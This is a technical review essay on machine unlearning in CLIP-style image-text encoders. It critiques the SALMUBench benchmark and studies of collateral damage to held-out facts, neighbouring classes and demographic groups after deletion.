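Low accuracy on a forget set doesn't show that a deletion removed the right amount. The encoder may still hold traces of the data, or it may now do worse on the subject than an encoder that never saw the data. Retraining without the deleted data would settle this, and both *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) and *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) call it the gold standard. For CLIP, that means another training run on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. Selvas-Sala and colleagues did such a run to build SALMUBench (CVPR 2026). Training took about 65 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

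### Two encoders and 774 invented people

The benchmark starts from 1,000 synthetic faces. Selvas-Sala and colleagues generated about 100 pictures of each, in varied settings and poses, and discarded distorted or inconsistent ones, which left 774 people and about 60,000 pictures. Each person received a name, city, job, blood type, phone number, email address and bank account number, with a name and country chosen to fit their apparent ethnicity. Each picture has one caption giving the person's name and one fact about them. A language model reworded the captions so that no two state the same fact in the same sentence.

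They then trained two ViT-B/16 encoders from scratch, with the same random seed and 32 passes over the same 400 million ordinary pairs. They also trained the exposed encoder (their "Compromised" model) on the 60,000 personal pairs, but not the reference encoder (their "Clean" model). The personal pairs made up 0.015% of the exposed encoder's data. The two encoders are almost equally good at ordinary tasks, with 63.8% and 63.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

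The exposed encoder learned the personal facts. In the main test, an encoder ranks 2,001 captions for each picture, of which one is right. The score is the average of 1 divided by the right caption's rank, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. The exposed encoder scores 0.236 and the reference encoder 0.001. In a second test, a simple classifier uses cosine similarity to tell right pairs from shuffled ones. It is correct 95.1% of the time with the exposed encoder and 60.2% with the reference encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The reference encoder probably beats guessing because a name often fits a person's apparent gender and ethnicity.

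The reference encoder does worse in the retrieval test than random ranking, which would score about 0.004, because the wrong captions include ordinary picture descriptions that fit any portrait better than an unknown person's phone number does. The retrieval score is therefore a poor detector of excessive deletion. The lowest possible score is 0.0005, so an encoder that had pushed the personal captions far too low would score about the same as one that had never seen them.

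### The facts kept back

Selvas-Sala and colleagues split the people at random into two groups of 387. The deletion request covers everything about half of the people in the first group, and half of the facts about every person in the second. The resulting forget set contains 30,468 pairs.

The remaining personal pairs form two sets that are held out from every deletion method. One contains the facts about the other half of the first group, and it measures damage to the model's associations about people who were not targeted for deletion. The other contains the remaining facts about the second group, and it measures damage to the other associations about people who had some facts deleted.

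A held-out score, unlike a retained score, can't be high merely because the method trained on the same pairs. The reference encoder provides a target for the deleted facts, which might otherwise be assumed to be zero. The average similarity for these facts is 0.322 in the exposed encoder and 0.142 in the reference encoder, so a result of 0.25 suggests incomplete deletion, and 0.02 suggests that the method lowered similarity too far. The encoders also learned the facts during pretraining, as a real encoder would, whereas many earlier tests added them afterwards by fine-tuning.

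Exact deletion would produce a third encoder, trained on the ordinary pairs and the held-out facts but not on the deleted ones. SALMUBench doesn't include one, so it takes its target for deleted facts from the reference encoder and its target for held-out facts from the exposed encoder. Both are reasonable stand-ins, but the third encoder might well give the deleted captions a similarity above 0.142, because it would have learned from 30,000 other examples to match this kind of portrait with this kind of sentence.

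### Nine methods at the same budget

Selvas-Sala and colleagues adapted nine methods to CLIP. VLUnlearn is their name for MultiDelete, and negative gradient is gradient ascent on the forget set. The generic-captions method trains the encoder on the forget set's pictures with harmless descriptions, while the shuffled-captions method pairs them with the wrong personal captions. Direct similarity minimisation lowers the similarity of the forgotten pairs and has no term to protect the retained ones. DELETE, which was designed for image classifiers, also lowers the similarity of the forgotten pairs but is meant to keep the original similarities on retained pairs. Fine-tuning uses 80,000 ordinary pairs and nothing from the forget set. Descent to Delete adds random noise to the weights.

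The results below are for the 5× budget, which allows a method to process five times as many pairs as the forget set contains. Descent to Delete has no budget. The last column gives the share of the held-out association that survives for the same people. With $s$ as their average similarity after deletion, it is

$$\text{survival} = \frac{s-0.143}{0.321-0.143}$$

The result is 100% if similarity stays at the exposed encoder's level and 0% if it falls to the reference encoder's.

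| Encoder or method | Retrieval of deleted facts | ImageNet accuracy, % | Similarity, deleted facts | Similarity, held-out, same people | Similarity, held-out, other people | Survival, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed encoder | 0.236 | 63.8 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 100% |
| Reference encoder | 0.001 | 63.3 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0% |
| Generic captions | 0.055 | 62.9 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 81% |
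| Descent to Delete | 0.008 | 64.4 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 48% |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 54.8 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 39% |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 63.8 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 38% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.003 | 63.8 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 37% |
| Negative gradient | 0.009 | 63.0 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.063 | −46% |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 63.4 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | −67% |
| DELETE | 0.001 | 63.2 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.023 | −67% |
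| Direct similarity minimisation | 0.001 | 61.5 | −0.429 | −0.425 | −0.420 | −319% |

CLIPErase brings retrieval of the deleted facts down to the reference encoder's level and lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the held-out facts have a similarity of 0.024, far below the 0.143 of an encoder that never saw them.

*CLIPErase* reports preserved performance on the retain set, which doesn't include the held-out facts. The version tested here is Selvas-Sala and colleagues' own, which replaces the original contrastive and KL terms with squared-error losses, so the original might do better or worse.

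Other measures also suggest that CLIPErase deleted too much. Similarity separates correct pairs from shuffled ones only 55.0% of the time for the CLIPErase encoder, compared with 60.2% for the reference encoder. The CLIPErase encoder matches a deleted person to the correct name, out of about 580, less than 0.05% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the reference encoder and 0.17% for random guessing. It seems to have lost some of the ordinary ability to tell which names suit which faces.

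### Deleted and held-out facts fall together

For all nine methods, the average similarity of held-out facts ends up within 0.01 of that of the deleted facts, so no setting can meet both targets. A method that lowers the similarity of the deleted facts to exactly 0.142 will also lower that of the held-out facts, and survival will be about zero. The generic captions method has the highest survival, 81%, because it deleted the least.

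Scores on facts about other people also fall as far as scores on facts about the same people, to within 0.005. This is harder to explain by overlap between specific embeddings. Different facts about one woman share her face and name, so if overlap were the cause, deleting her phone number should weaken the model's association with her job more than its association with a stranger's job. The equal falls suggest that these methods weaken something all the personal pairs have in common. Selvas-Sala and colleagues describe this effect as erasing broader "templates" of sensitive associations.

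The exposed encoder's training may explain this common part. With a batch size of 8,192, an average batch contained only 1.2 personal pairs, so nearly all the captions that competed with a portrait's own came from ordinary web pictures. The encoder could therefore greatly lower its loss by moving all personal portraits towards all personal captions, without learning which number belonged to whom.

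The exposed encoder must also have learned individual facts, because it separates right pairs from shuffled ones 95% of the time. But when Selvas-Sala and colleagues reduced each caption to the bare name and value, the gap between the two encoders shrank from 0.180 to 0.032. Most of the gap should have remained if the similarity came mainly from knowing the name and the value, so this result suggests that much of the similarity is common to right and shuffled pairs. The average similarity of shuffled pairs in the exposed encoder would measure this common part directly, and anyone can compute it with the data, models and evaluation scripts they released.

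### Forgetting without a forget set

Fine-tuning reduces retrieval of the deleted facts from 0.236 to 0.003 without using the forget set, and it needs very little training to do so. In the supplement, Selvas-Sala and colleagues report a score of 0.004 at the 1× budget, after training on 30,468 ordinary pairs at one-thousandth of the pretraining learning rate. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, to 64.6%.

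Descent to Delete doesn't target the forgotten pairs either, and it lowers retrieval to 0.008 while slightly raising ImageNet accuracy. Random noise alone is unlikely to raise accuracy, so this version may also train on some retained data, as the original algorithm does.

The exposed encoder's memory of these facts is evidently fragile, perhaps because they were a small part of its training. This weakens the case for the methods that look best. VLUnlearn has the same ImageNet accuracy as fine-tuning and almost the same survival, 38% against 37%. Its only visible advantage is in retrieval, where it scores 0.001 instead of 0.003, and both scores are below random ranking. Most of what VLUnlearn achieves here might come from further training on retained pairs. A fair test of any deletion method would measure how much it adds to fine-tuning with the same budget.

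### Three ways to fail

Selvas-Sala and colleagues sort the failures into three types.

- Catastrophic damage. Shuffled captions and direct similarity minimisation delete the facts but lower general ability, by 9.0 and 2.3 points on ImageNet.
- Over-generalised forgetting. DELETE, CLIPErase and negative gradient keep most of their ImageNet accuracy but also erase held-out facts.
- Ineffective forgetting. Generic captions does the least harm, but the encoder still retrieves deleted facts far more often than the reference encoder does.

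Selvas-Sala and colleagues take a similarity for deleted facts below the reference encoder's 0.142 as a sign of over-generalised forgetting. This rule is too lenient because it detects only methods that overshoot the deletion target, whereas the request required the similarity for held-out facts not to change at all. VLUnlearn passes at 0.210, but its held-out facts have still lost 62% of the similarity they gained from exposure. Selvas-Sala and colleagues' conclusion that no method avoids all three failures fits the survival figures better than this rule.

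Aiming for the reference encoder's similarity of 0.142 would still reduce the overshoot. At larger budgets, the similarity of deleted facts settles at about 0.01 for DELETE and 0.02 for CLIPErase, which suggests that the losses as implemented push it towards zero. A developer could estimate the reference level from a public encoder, without retraining anything. An OpenCLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M, which never saw these invented people, gives the same captions an average similarity of 0.149. The closeness of the two values also shows that the 0.142 target is not a chance result of one training run.

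### Deleting what was never there

Selvas-Sala and colleagues also applied four of the methods to the reference encoder, which has no personal facts to delete, so any damage comes from the procedure itself.

| Method | ImageNet loss, exposed encoder | ImageNet loss, reference encoder | Held-out similarity, reference encoder (0.143 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic captions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.148 |
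| Negative gradient | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.112 |
| Direct similarity minimisation | 2.3 | 2.2 | −0.368 |
| Shuffled captions | 9.0 | 2.7 | 0.185 |

Losses are in percentage points, and similarities are for held-out facts about the same people. Direct similarity minimisation lowers ImageNet accuracy almost as much on the reference encoder, which has nothing to forget, so most of this loss comes from the procedure itself. The same is true of the small loss from generic captions. Less than a third of the ImageNet loss from shuffled captions appears on the reference encoder. One likely reason is that the exposed encoder scores the right captions much higher than the wrong ones, so training on the wrong ones produces larger errors and larger changes to the weights.

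The two similarity-lowering methods predictably distort the reference encoder because neither has a stopping rule. Ending training once the forget set's similarity reached about 0.14 would have left this encoder unchanged. The check also omits CLIPErase, DELETE and VLUnlearn, for which it would be most informative because they have terms that protect retained data. Running them on the reference encoder would show whether those terms prevent unnecessary damage.

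### Larger budgets and other learning rates

Extra training helps some methods and ruins others. The supplement gives results for budgets up to 20×, with each method's settings unchanged.

| Method | ImageNet, 5× | ImageNet, 20× | Held-out similarity, 5× | Held-out similarity, 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLUnlearn | 63.8 | 64.3 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| CLIPErase | 63.4 | 64.2 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| DELETE | 63.2 | 64.3 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
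| Generic captions | 62.9 | 61.7 | 0.288 | 0.258 |
| Negative gradient | 63.0 | 58.7 | 0.061 | −0.638 |
| Direct similarity minimisation | 61.5 | 46.9 | −0.425 | −0.967 |

Quadrupling the training budget for CLIPErase and DELETE raises ImageNet accuracy above the exposed encoder's 63.8%, but the held-out facts stay as damaged as before. Retained web pairs can repair general ability but contain none of the lost personal facts. A developer who checked only retrieval and ImageNet accuracy would wrongly think the extra training had removed the last side effects.

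CLIPErase also weakens the match between pictures of people in the forget set and captions that contain no personal facts. The average similarity is 0.225 at 5×, compared with 0.305 in the exposed encoder. It recovers only to 0.253 at 20×, even though the rules allow training on these pairs.

The number of training steps matters most for the methods without a protective term. With direct similarity minimisation, the score on the deleted facts falls from 0.262 at 1× to −0.429 at 5×, passing the target of 0.142. The extreme score at 5× therefore reflects when training stopped as much as it reflects the method.

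A learning-rate sweep at the 5× budget gives some support to the three failure types. With generic captions, higher rates reduced ImageNet accuracy but never brought retrieval down to the target. With negative gradient, rates high enough to reach the retrieval target pushed the deleted facts' similarity well below 0.142 and eventually destroyed ImageNet accuracy. Selvas-Sala and colleagues conclude that the failure types are robust properties of the methods. But the sweep covers only two of the nine methods, and neither has a term that protects retained data. CLIPErase and DELETE each ran at a single learning rate, so a lower one might overshoot less.

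### Similarity is not the same as knowledge

SALMUBench scores the held-out sets only by average similarity, which can fall without changing any ranking. If every personal caption became 0.1 less similar to every portrait, the right phone number would still rank above all the wrong ones. Survival, as calculated above, therefore doesn't measure the share of held-out facts that the encoder retains.

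Direct similarity minimisation at the 1× budget had nearly this effect on the deleted facts. Their average similarity fell by a third of the gap between the two encoders, but similarity still distinguished correct pairs from shuffled ones 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% before deletion. Held-out survival was 67% at that point, although the encoder may have lost almost no facts.

Survival can also stay high when the deleted facts are practically gone. Training on shuffled captions at the 20× budget leaves both deleted and held-out facts at a similarity of 0.250, for a survival of 60%, but for the deleted facts, similarity separates right pairs from shuffled ones only 55.1% of the time. This training teaches the encoder to match any of these faces with any of these sentences, which keeps similarity high without preserving the facts.

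VLUnlearn's 38% may be of this kind. Its deleted facts have the same average similarity as its held-out facts, and the encoder separates right from wrong among them only 54.2% of the time. If so, the remaining similarity belongs to the common part, and the individual held-out facts could be almost as thoroughly erased as the deleted ones. With generic captions, the encoder still separates right from shuffled pairs 90.7% of the time, so many of the individual facts probably remain, including those meant to be deleted. Their retrieval score may have fallen mainly because training on harmless descriptions moved those descriptions above the personal captions in the ranking.

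*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, notes that deleting a concept from an image generator can also make a classifier's confidence collapse while CLIP similarity falls only slightly, and advises reporting both. The equivalent for SALMUBench would be to run the retrieval test and the shuffled-pair test on the two held-out sets. There is strong evidence that the link between faces and personal data weakens broadly, but the number of individual facts lost will remain unknown until someone runs these tests.

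### Uniform people and a very large request

The invented data are unusually uniform. All the portraits come from one image generator, and without names and values, the captions average about six words and draw on a vocabulary of 901 words. An encoder can easily learn to recognise this kind of pair, which may be why the common part is so prominent. Real personal data are scattered over news photos, staff pages and social media posts. Deleting one person's data from such a mixture might do less harm to strangers and more to other facts about that person.

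Selvas-Sala and colleagues compared the synthetic faces with real ones by measuring how similar 100 portraits of each kind were to phrases such as "a photo of a person" in the reference encoder. Both sets had an average similarity of 0.2128. They acknowledge that the small sample could miss subtler differences. The test also provides little evidence of uniformity, because two sets of pictures can match "a person" equally well and still be easy to tell apart in other respects.

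The size of the deletion request also matters, because it covers half of all the personal pairs and involves about 580 of the 774 people. It's not surprising that a method made to lower the similarity of half the personal pairs also lowers it for the rest. A real erasure request would usually concern one person, who has about 78 pairs in this dataset. The results don't show that the same methods would damage everyone else's associations as much after such a small request, but the released data could be used to test this directly.

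### Hidden or removed

SALMUBench doesn't test relearning, which would show whether the facts are gone or just hard to retrieve. The usual test fine-tunes the altered model on a small part of the deleted data and measures how much of the rest it recovers. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applied this test to a model that answers questions about images. Fine-tuning on 20% of the forgotten data raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten questions only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

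Selvas-Sala and colleagues leave to future work whether further training can restore the deleted facts. This matters because if a short run on ordinary pairs can make the facts irretrievable, another short run might bring them back. The reference encoder would provide a useful baseline for the test. Any encoder can learn a phone number from scratch, but if the altered encoder learned it faster than the reference encoder, that would be evidence of hidden knowledge. The same test on held-out facts would show whether the collateral loss is permanent.

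### No examples of facts to keep

The benchmark's rules may also have made selective deletion harder than necessary. They let methods train on the forget set, on about 120,000 ordinary web pairs, and on synthetic portraits with harmless captions. None of this material contains a personal fact that should survive, so an encoder could drop every link between portraits and personal facts and still fit the training data well.

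*SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) studies deletion in generative models, which answer questions in words. For example, a model must forget a person's date of birth but still answer questions about the same person's hobbies. Both answers may depend on the same picture and internal features, so suppressing one can damage the other. The method trains the model on the permitted answers and keeps some of its internal values close to those of a frozen copy. This may protect only the facts the developer listed.

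Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught generative models about 60 synthetic people, then tried to delete five of them. With one method on Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy on questions about the deleted people's attributes fell from 98.6% to 44.8%, while accuracy for everyone else fell only from 100% to 93.7%. Deletion can therefore affect facts about some people much more than facts about others, at least when the developer has records of the people to keep. Another method lowered the two figures to 12.4% and 9.1%, close to the model's scores before it had learned about any of the 60 people.

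Partial deletion left indirect ways to retrieve information about the same people. After the more selective method, the model answered 75.6% of questions that required combining clues about these people, slightly more than the 71.1% before deletion.

A version of SALMUBench could combine the two approaches by letting methods train on half of the held-out facts and scoring them on the other half. If the model kept the unseen half, the losses in the original benchmark would be due largely to the choice of retained data. If it still lost them along with the deleted facts, the developer would have to list every association worth keeping, which is impossible for an encoder trained on 400 million pairs.

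## Which neighbours and groups are harmed

If the damage followed a known pattern, developers could protect the associations most at risk even when they can't list every one worth keeping. Studies that score each neighbour or group separately suggest three patterns. Damage can fade with distance from the deleted concept, vary with one attribute such as gender, or affect a whole type of association.

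### Removing young women from a face classifier

Haruna and colleagues sorted the 19,962 test photos of CelebA into young women, young men, old women and old men. CLIP labelled each photo by choosing among four sentences, such as "a photo of a young woman". They then tried to remove young women in three ways:

- Prompt erasure replaces the embedding of the "young woman" sentence with zeros, so no photo matches it.
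- Prompt reweighting does the same, but first adds part of that embedding to the other three sentences. The most similar sentence gets the largest share.
- The refusal vector is the projection behind their claim that perfect forgetting is impossible. It removes the direction that separates the average young woman from everyone else.

To measure the effect on the other groups, they define a redistribution score. With $a_k$ and $a_k'$ as the accuracy on group $k$ before and after deletion, it is

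$$\text{RS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k\,\neq\,\text{young women}} \left|a_k' - a_k\right|$$

The next table gives the results for ViT-B/32 in per cent, except for the score, which is in percentage points. Haruna and colleagues publish the changes for each group, and the accuracies are calculated from those changes.

| Method | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men | Redistribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
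| CLIP, unmodified | 98.76 | 92.44 | 25.78 | 45.40 | |
| Prompt erasure | 0.00 | 93.32 | 96.97 | 45.43 | 24.03 |
| Prompt reweighting | 0.00 | 78.33 | 95.77 | 74.15 | 37.62 |
| Refusal vector | 64.30 | 62.58 | 25.88 | 10.95 | 21.47 |

The score treats gains and losses in accuracy alike, which makes it a poor measure of harm. Prompt erasure scores 24.03 although no remaining group lost accuracy. The refusal vector has the lowest score, yet it cut accuracy by 30 points for young men and 34 for old men. The average loss is 0 points for prompt erasure, 4.7 for prompt reweighting and 21.4 for the refusal vector, so counting only losses reverses the order of the best and worst methods.

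Their fairness measure, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, has a similar problem because it includes the group they meant to delete. Prompt erasure widens the gap from 73 to 97 points because it reduces accuracy on young women to zero, as intended. Among the other three groups, the gap shrinks under every method, from 67 points to 52 with prompt erasure, 22 with prompt reweighting and 52 with the refusal vector.

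### Along gender or along age

Haruna and colleagues conclude that deletion shifts errors along gender rather than age, because accuracy on old women changes by over 60 points under both prompt methods, while accuracy on young men hardly changes under prompt erasure. Prompt erasure had the same effect in the other two models, raising accuracy on old women from 36.5% to 97.7% in ViT-L/14 and from 30.3% to 96.1% in ViT-B/16.

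Removing one of four labels can only affect photos to which CLIP had assigned that label. The 71-point gain for old women therefore means that CLIP had labelled at least 71% of them "young woman" before the deletion. CelebA records age only as young or not, so many of these women may be middle-aged. The deletion removed a mistake that CLIP was already making and didn't change the encoder. The results table doesn't list how many young women's photos now receive each wrong label. The most likely one is "old woman", and Haruna and colleagues show one example.

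Prompt reweighting also seems to have shifted errors from old men to young men. Accuracy rose 29 points for old men and fell 14 for young men, whereas prompt erasure had left both groups almost unchanged. The simplest explanation is that the new sentence embeddings made CLIP label more men as old, whatever their age.

The embeddings of the photos do differ more by gender than by age. The mean embeddings of young and old women have a cosine similarity of 0.945, and those of young and old men 0.935. For groups of the same age but different gender, the figures are 0.885 and 0.878. A simple geometry would produce these numbers. Suppose each mean is the sum of a part common to all faces, a gender part of length $g$ and an age part of length $a$, all at right angles, with a total length of 1. The gender part reverses between women and men, and the age part between young and old, so

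$$\cos(\text{same gender}) = 1-2a^2, \qquad \cos(\text{same age}) = 1-2g^2$$

The average similarity is 0.940 between groups of the same gender and 0.882 between groups of the same age, which gives $a$ = 0.17 and $g$ = 0.24. Changing gender therefore moves the mean embedding 1.4 times as far as changing age does. All four groups look alike because their mean embeddings share a common part. Without it, the similarity would be 0.33 for groups of the same gender and −0.33 for groups of the same age.

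This covers only the photos, but the label also depends on the sentences. A young woman's photo $x$ becomes "old woman" instead of "young man" when

$$x\cdot(w_{\text{old woman}} - w_{\text{young man}}) > 0$$

where $w$ is a sentence embedding. "Young woman" and "old woman" share a noun, while "young woman" and "young man" share only an adjective. The pattern could come partly from how CLIP weighs those words. Deleting each of the four groups in turn, with several wordings, would help separate the two explanations. Haruna and colleagues deleted only young women.

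### Damage that fades with distance

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* gives a mathematical reason to expect damage to fade with distance. In linear regression, gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$ raises the expected error on a retained example $x_q$, compared with retraining, by an amount roughly proportional to

$$(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$$

An example with an overlap of 0.8 is therefore harmed four times as much as one with an overlap of 0.4. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* found the same tendency in a classifier of handwritten digits. After the digit 9 was deleted, the digits whose features were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

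A second result shows why training on retained neighbours isn't a complete remedy. The method here gives the deleted examples random labels while training on all the retained ones. In the paper's idealised setting, the model's predictions on the retained training examples can exactly match those of a retrained model. But a new example that overlaps with the deleted data can still get a different score, because the random labels have distorted the model's predictions in that part of the space. Testing on a neighbour's training photos may therefore miss harm that appears on new photos of the same neighbour.

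Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGPVT*, tested the fading pattern on people and characters. They altered LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3, which give written answers to questions about images, and used CLIP embeddings only to measure how similar two concepts look. After they deleted the concept of Joe Biden, accuracy on seven other concepts was lower for those that looked more like him.

Seven points are few to support the reported smooth gradient. The concepts similar to Biden include other politicians, such as Donald Trump and Nancy Pelosi, while the less similar ones include Hello Kitty and Mario. Damage to all politicians, regardless of their looks, could produce much the same plot. Testing politicians who look nothing like Biden, and lookalikes from other professions, would separate the effect of appearance from that of profession.

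Their main results are averages over related concepts that GPT-4 chose for each target. For Trump, it chose Biden, Hillary Clinton, Ivanka and Melania Trump, Mike Pence and Vladimir Putin, and for Biden, it chose Trump, Pelosi and Putin. The table gives percentage accuracy on these related people for two sizes of LLaVA.

| Method | Trump deleted, 7B | Trump deleted, 13B | Biden deleted, 7B | Biden deleted, 13B |
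|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 93.1 | 91.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 18.8 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 46.1 |
| NPO (a bounded form of gradient ascent) | 20.8 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 24.8 | 86.3 | 73.0 | 50.2 |
| FTTP (an earlier method by the same group) | 24.0 | 87.0 | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| SGPVT | 27.4 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 56.1 |

In all of these tests, accuracy on the deleted person ended between 3.7% and 14.8%. Accuracy on general questions fell by less than five points, from 58.2% in the smaller model and 62.3% in the larger. General tests would therefore miss nearly all of the damage to related people.

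Visual similarity can't explain the differences between the two models, because two people look equally alike whichever model the developer alters. After gradient ascent on Trump, the smaller model lost 74 points on related people and the larger one lost only 6. After gradient ascent on Biden, the smaller model lost 30 points and the larger one lost 53.

Longer training can also do more harm to related concepts. In a test of SGPVT, accuracy on these concepts was 98.5% after 5 steps, 72.1% after 15 and 0.5% after 30. Accuracy on the target was already down to 12% after 15 steps, so the later steps added little forgetting but caused most of the damage to related concepts.

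SGPVT tries to protect neighbours without needing a list of them. LLaVA receives an image as a set of vectors. The method picks the ones most relevant to the person's name and rotates each of them in a random direction. With $\hat v$ as the vector scaled to length 1, $n$ as a random direction at right angles to it and $s$ as the chosen similarity, the artificial neighbour is

$$\tilde v = s\,\hat v + \sqrt{1-s^2}\;n$$

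Training then keeps the model's answers for these artificial neighbours close to the original model's. The gain is small. When the smaller model is trained to forget Trump, SGPVT scores 2.6 points higher than the KL penalty but still 66 points below the original model. One possible reason is that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never points towards a real neighbour, such as Mike Pence.

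These results are only indirect evidence about CLIP-style encoders. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, but the test measures the whole model's answers, so the damage may be in how the language model names people. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that damage increases with similarity, but it assumes that similar embeddings respond to training in similar ways, which is most of the conclusion.

In their examples, after Biden was deleted, one model described a photo of Pelosi as an unnamed politician, while another called her Hillary Clinton. Accuracy counts both answers as errors, but a wrong name can do more harm than a missing one. In an encoder used for search, the equivalent of a wrong name is returning the wrong person's photos.

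### Sibling classes in CLIP

*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* measures harm to neighbours in CLIP by deleting one kind of monkey or turtle and testing accuracy on the three other kinds in its group. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that RN50 kept after deletion by gradient ascent.

| Test images | Marmoset deleted | Box turtle deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Three sibling classes | 1.6 | 18.9 |
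| CIFAR-10 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| ObjectNet | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| Food | 37.6 | 65.7 |
| All of ImageNet | 53.8 | 70.4 |
| STL | 68.8 | 84.6 |

The siblings lose the most accuracy in both tests, but similarity doesn't explain the other losses. CIFAR-10 contains no turtles, yet it loses almost as much accuracy as the other turtles. STL has mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10 in larger pictures, but it keeps four times as much of its accuracy. This may be because small, blurry pictures are easier to disrupt.

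The test also makes damage to siblings especially likely because it labels all the monkeys "monkey". Pushing marmosets away from that word directly interferes with the label used to classify the other monkeys. Using a separate name for each kind would test deletion by name more fairly.

A rerun by Lin and colleagues is weak evidence that siblings are safe, because its sibling scores may actually cover the other 999 ImageNet classes. After gradient ascent on box turtles, RN50 is reported to have kept 72.7% of its accuracy on the other turtles and 68.1% on ImageNet, which would suggest no extra damage to siblings. The accuracies behind these shares are 35.40% and 35.39%, and for RN101 they are 38.76% and 38.75%. Three turtle classes are unlikely to match the ImageNet average so closely for both models.

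Results for single classes are rarer. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* reports them in an appendix for TIFS, its three-stage method, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Class | Accuracy before, % | Ship deleted | Airplane deleted | Cat deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 81.5 | −3.0 | −81.5 | −8.8 |
| Automobile | 97.6 | −15.4 | −10.0 | −12.0 |
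| Bird | 85.6 | −0.2 | −6.9 | +3.0 |
| Cat | 68.6 | −8.7 | +3.7 | −68.6 |
| Deer | 59.4 | −18.1 | −10.5 | −17.1 |
| Dog | 67.7 | −4.8 | −16.2 | −11.1 |
| Frog | 48.4 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Horse | 84.3 | −10.6 | −5.8 | −8.4 |
| Ship | 68.1 | −68.1 | −7.6 | −16.6 |
| Truck | 54.5 | +24.1 | +9.6 | −9.9 |

Deleting ships lowers average accuracy on the other nine classes by only 4.1 points, but deer lose 18 points and trucks gain 24. Deleting airplanes lowers accuracy on dogs more than deleting cats does. Deer lose at least ten points every time, which suggests that some classes are fragile whichever class is deleted. Researchers who delete only one class could easily mistake this fragility for closeness to that class.

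TIFS also trains on these classes as it deletes, and this training may have repaired some of the damage to close neighbours. The table therefore doesn't refute the fading pattern, but it does show that similarity alone poorly predicts which class will lose accuracy after TIFS.

### Telling the patterns apart

The three patterns may share a cause. If training changes an image-text score in proportion to how much both the image and the text overlap with the deleted pair, damage would fade with distance when items differ in many ways, and follow a single attribute when that attribute accounts for most of the differences. It would reach a whole kind of item when the encoder gives all the images of that kind similar embeddings and does the same for all the texts, as happened with the personal facts that Selvas-Sala and colleagues held out.

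In a hypothetical example, a developer deletes the link between one actress's face and her phone number, then tests four other associations. The table lists the damage expected under each pattern and shows which comparisons distinguish the patterns.

| Association tested | Fades with distance | Follows gender | Whole type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number of a woman who looks like her | Large | Large | Large |
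| Phone number of a woman who looks very different | Small | Large | Large |
| Phone number of a man who looks very different | Small | Small | Large |
| Ordinary caption for a photo of the lookalike | Large | Large | Small |

A test with only the first row can't distinguish the three, because they all predict the same result. The test set needs neighbours at several distances, including distant items that share an attribute or type with the target and close items of a different type, such as the ordinary caption in the last row. The developer should measure the distances with the original encoder, for both images and texts.

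The photos and facts used for testing must be kept out of the deletion training. Tests must also cover several deletion targets to distinguish classes that are easily damaged by any deletion from those damaged because they are close to the target. Each group needs enough images to detect a gradual decline, since at 70% accuracy, a score from 100 images has a margin of error of about nine points.

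Scoring has to report gains and losses separately and record which wrong label replaces the right one. For classification, evaluators should also test the original encoder with the deleted label removed. In the CelebA study, this check gives exactly the same result as prompt erasure, so the entire 71-point gain for old women comes from removing the label.

Some measures discount damage to neighbours. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) deletes a whole dataset from CLIP and averages the accuracy lost on others. It gives less weight to datasets that resemble the deleted one, on the grounds that related classes, such as "biking" and "motorbike", are bound to be affected. This may be fair when ranking methods by their effect on unrelated knowledge, but it gives the least weight to the datasets most likely to lose accuracy.

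A method can also spread forgetting to neighbours deliberately. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, argue that a model could reconstruct a deleted face from very similar ones, so some forgetting of those faces may be desirable. Their method, for an image classifier rather than CLIP, pushes the model to forget other images in proportion to their similarity to the target. Deleting sketches of lions or scissors also made the model misclassify photos, paintings and clip art of them, with error rates of up to 98% and 99%. On CIFAR-10, with that part of the method turned off, the other nine classes kept an average of 98.5% of their accuracy, though a neighbouring class could still have lost much more than the average.

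## The altered encoder inside larger systems

Larger systems use the encoder differently from zero-shot classification. LLaVA takes a vector for each patch of a photo from CLIP's image encoder, and a small network called the connector translates those vectors into inputs for a language model. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, whose output guides image generation. Researchers usually test an altered encoder by putting it into such a system, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing ordinary performance and safety before and after.

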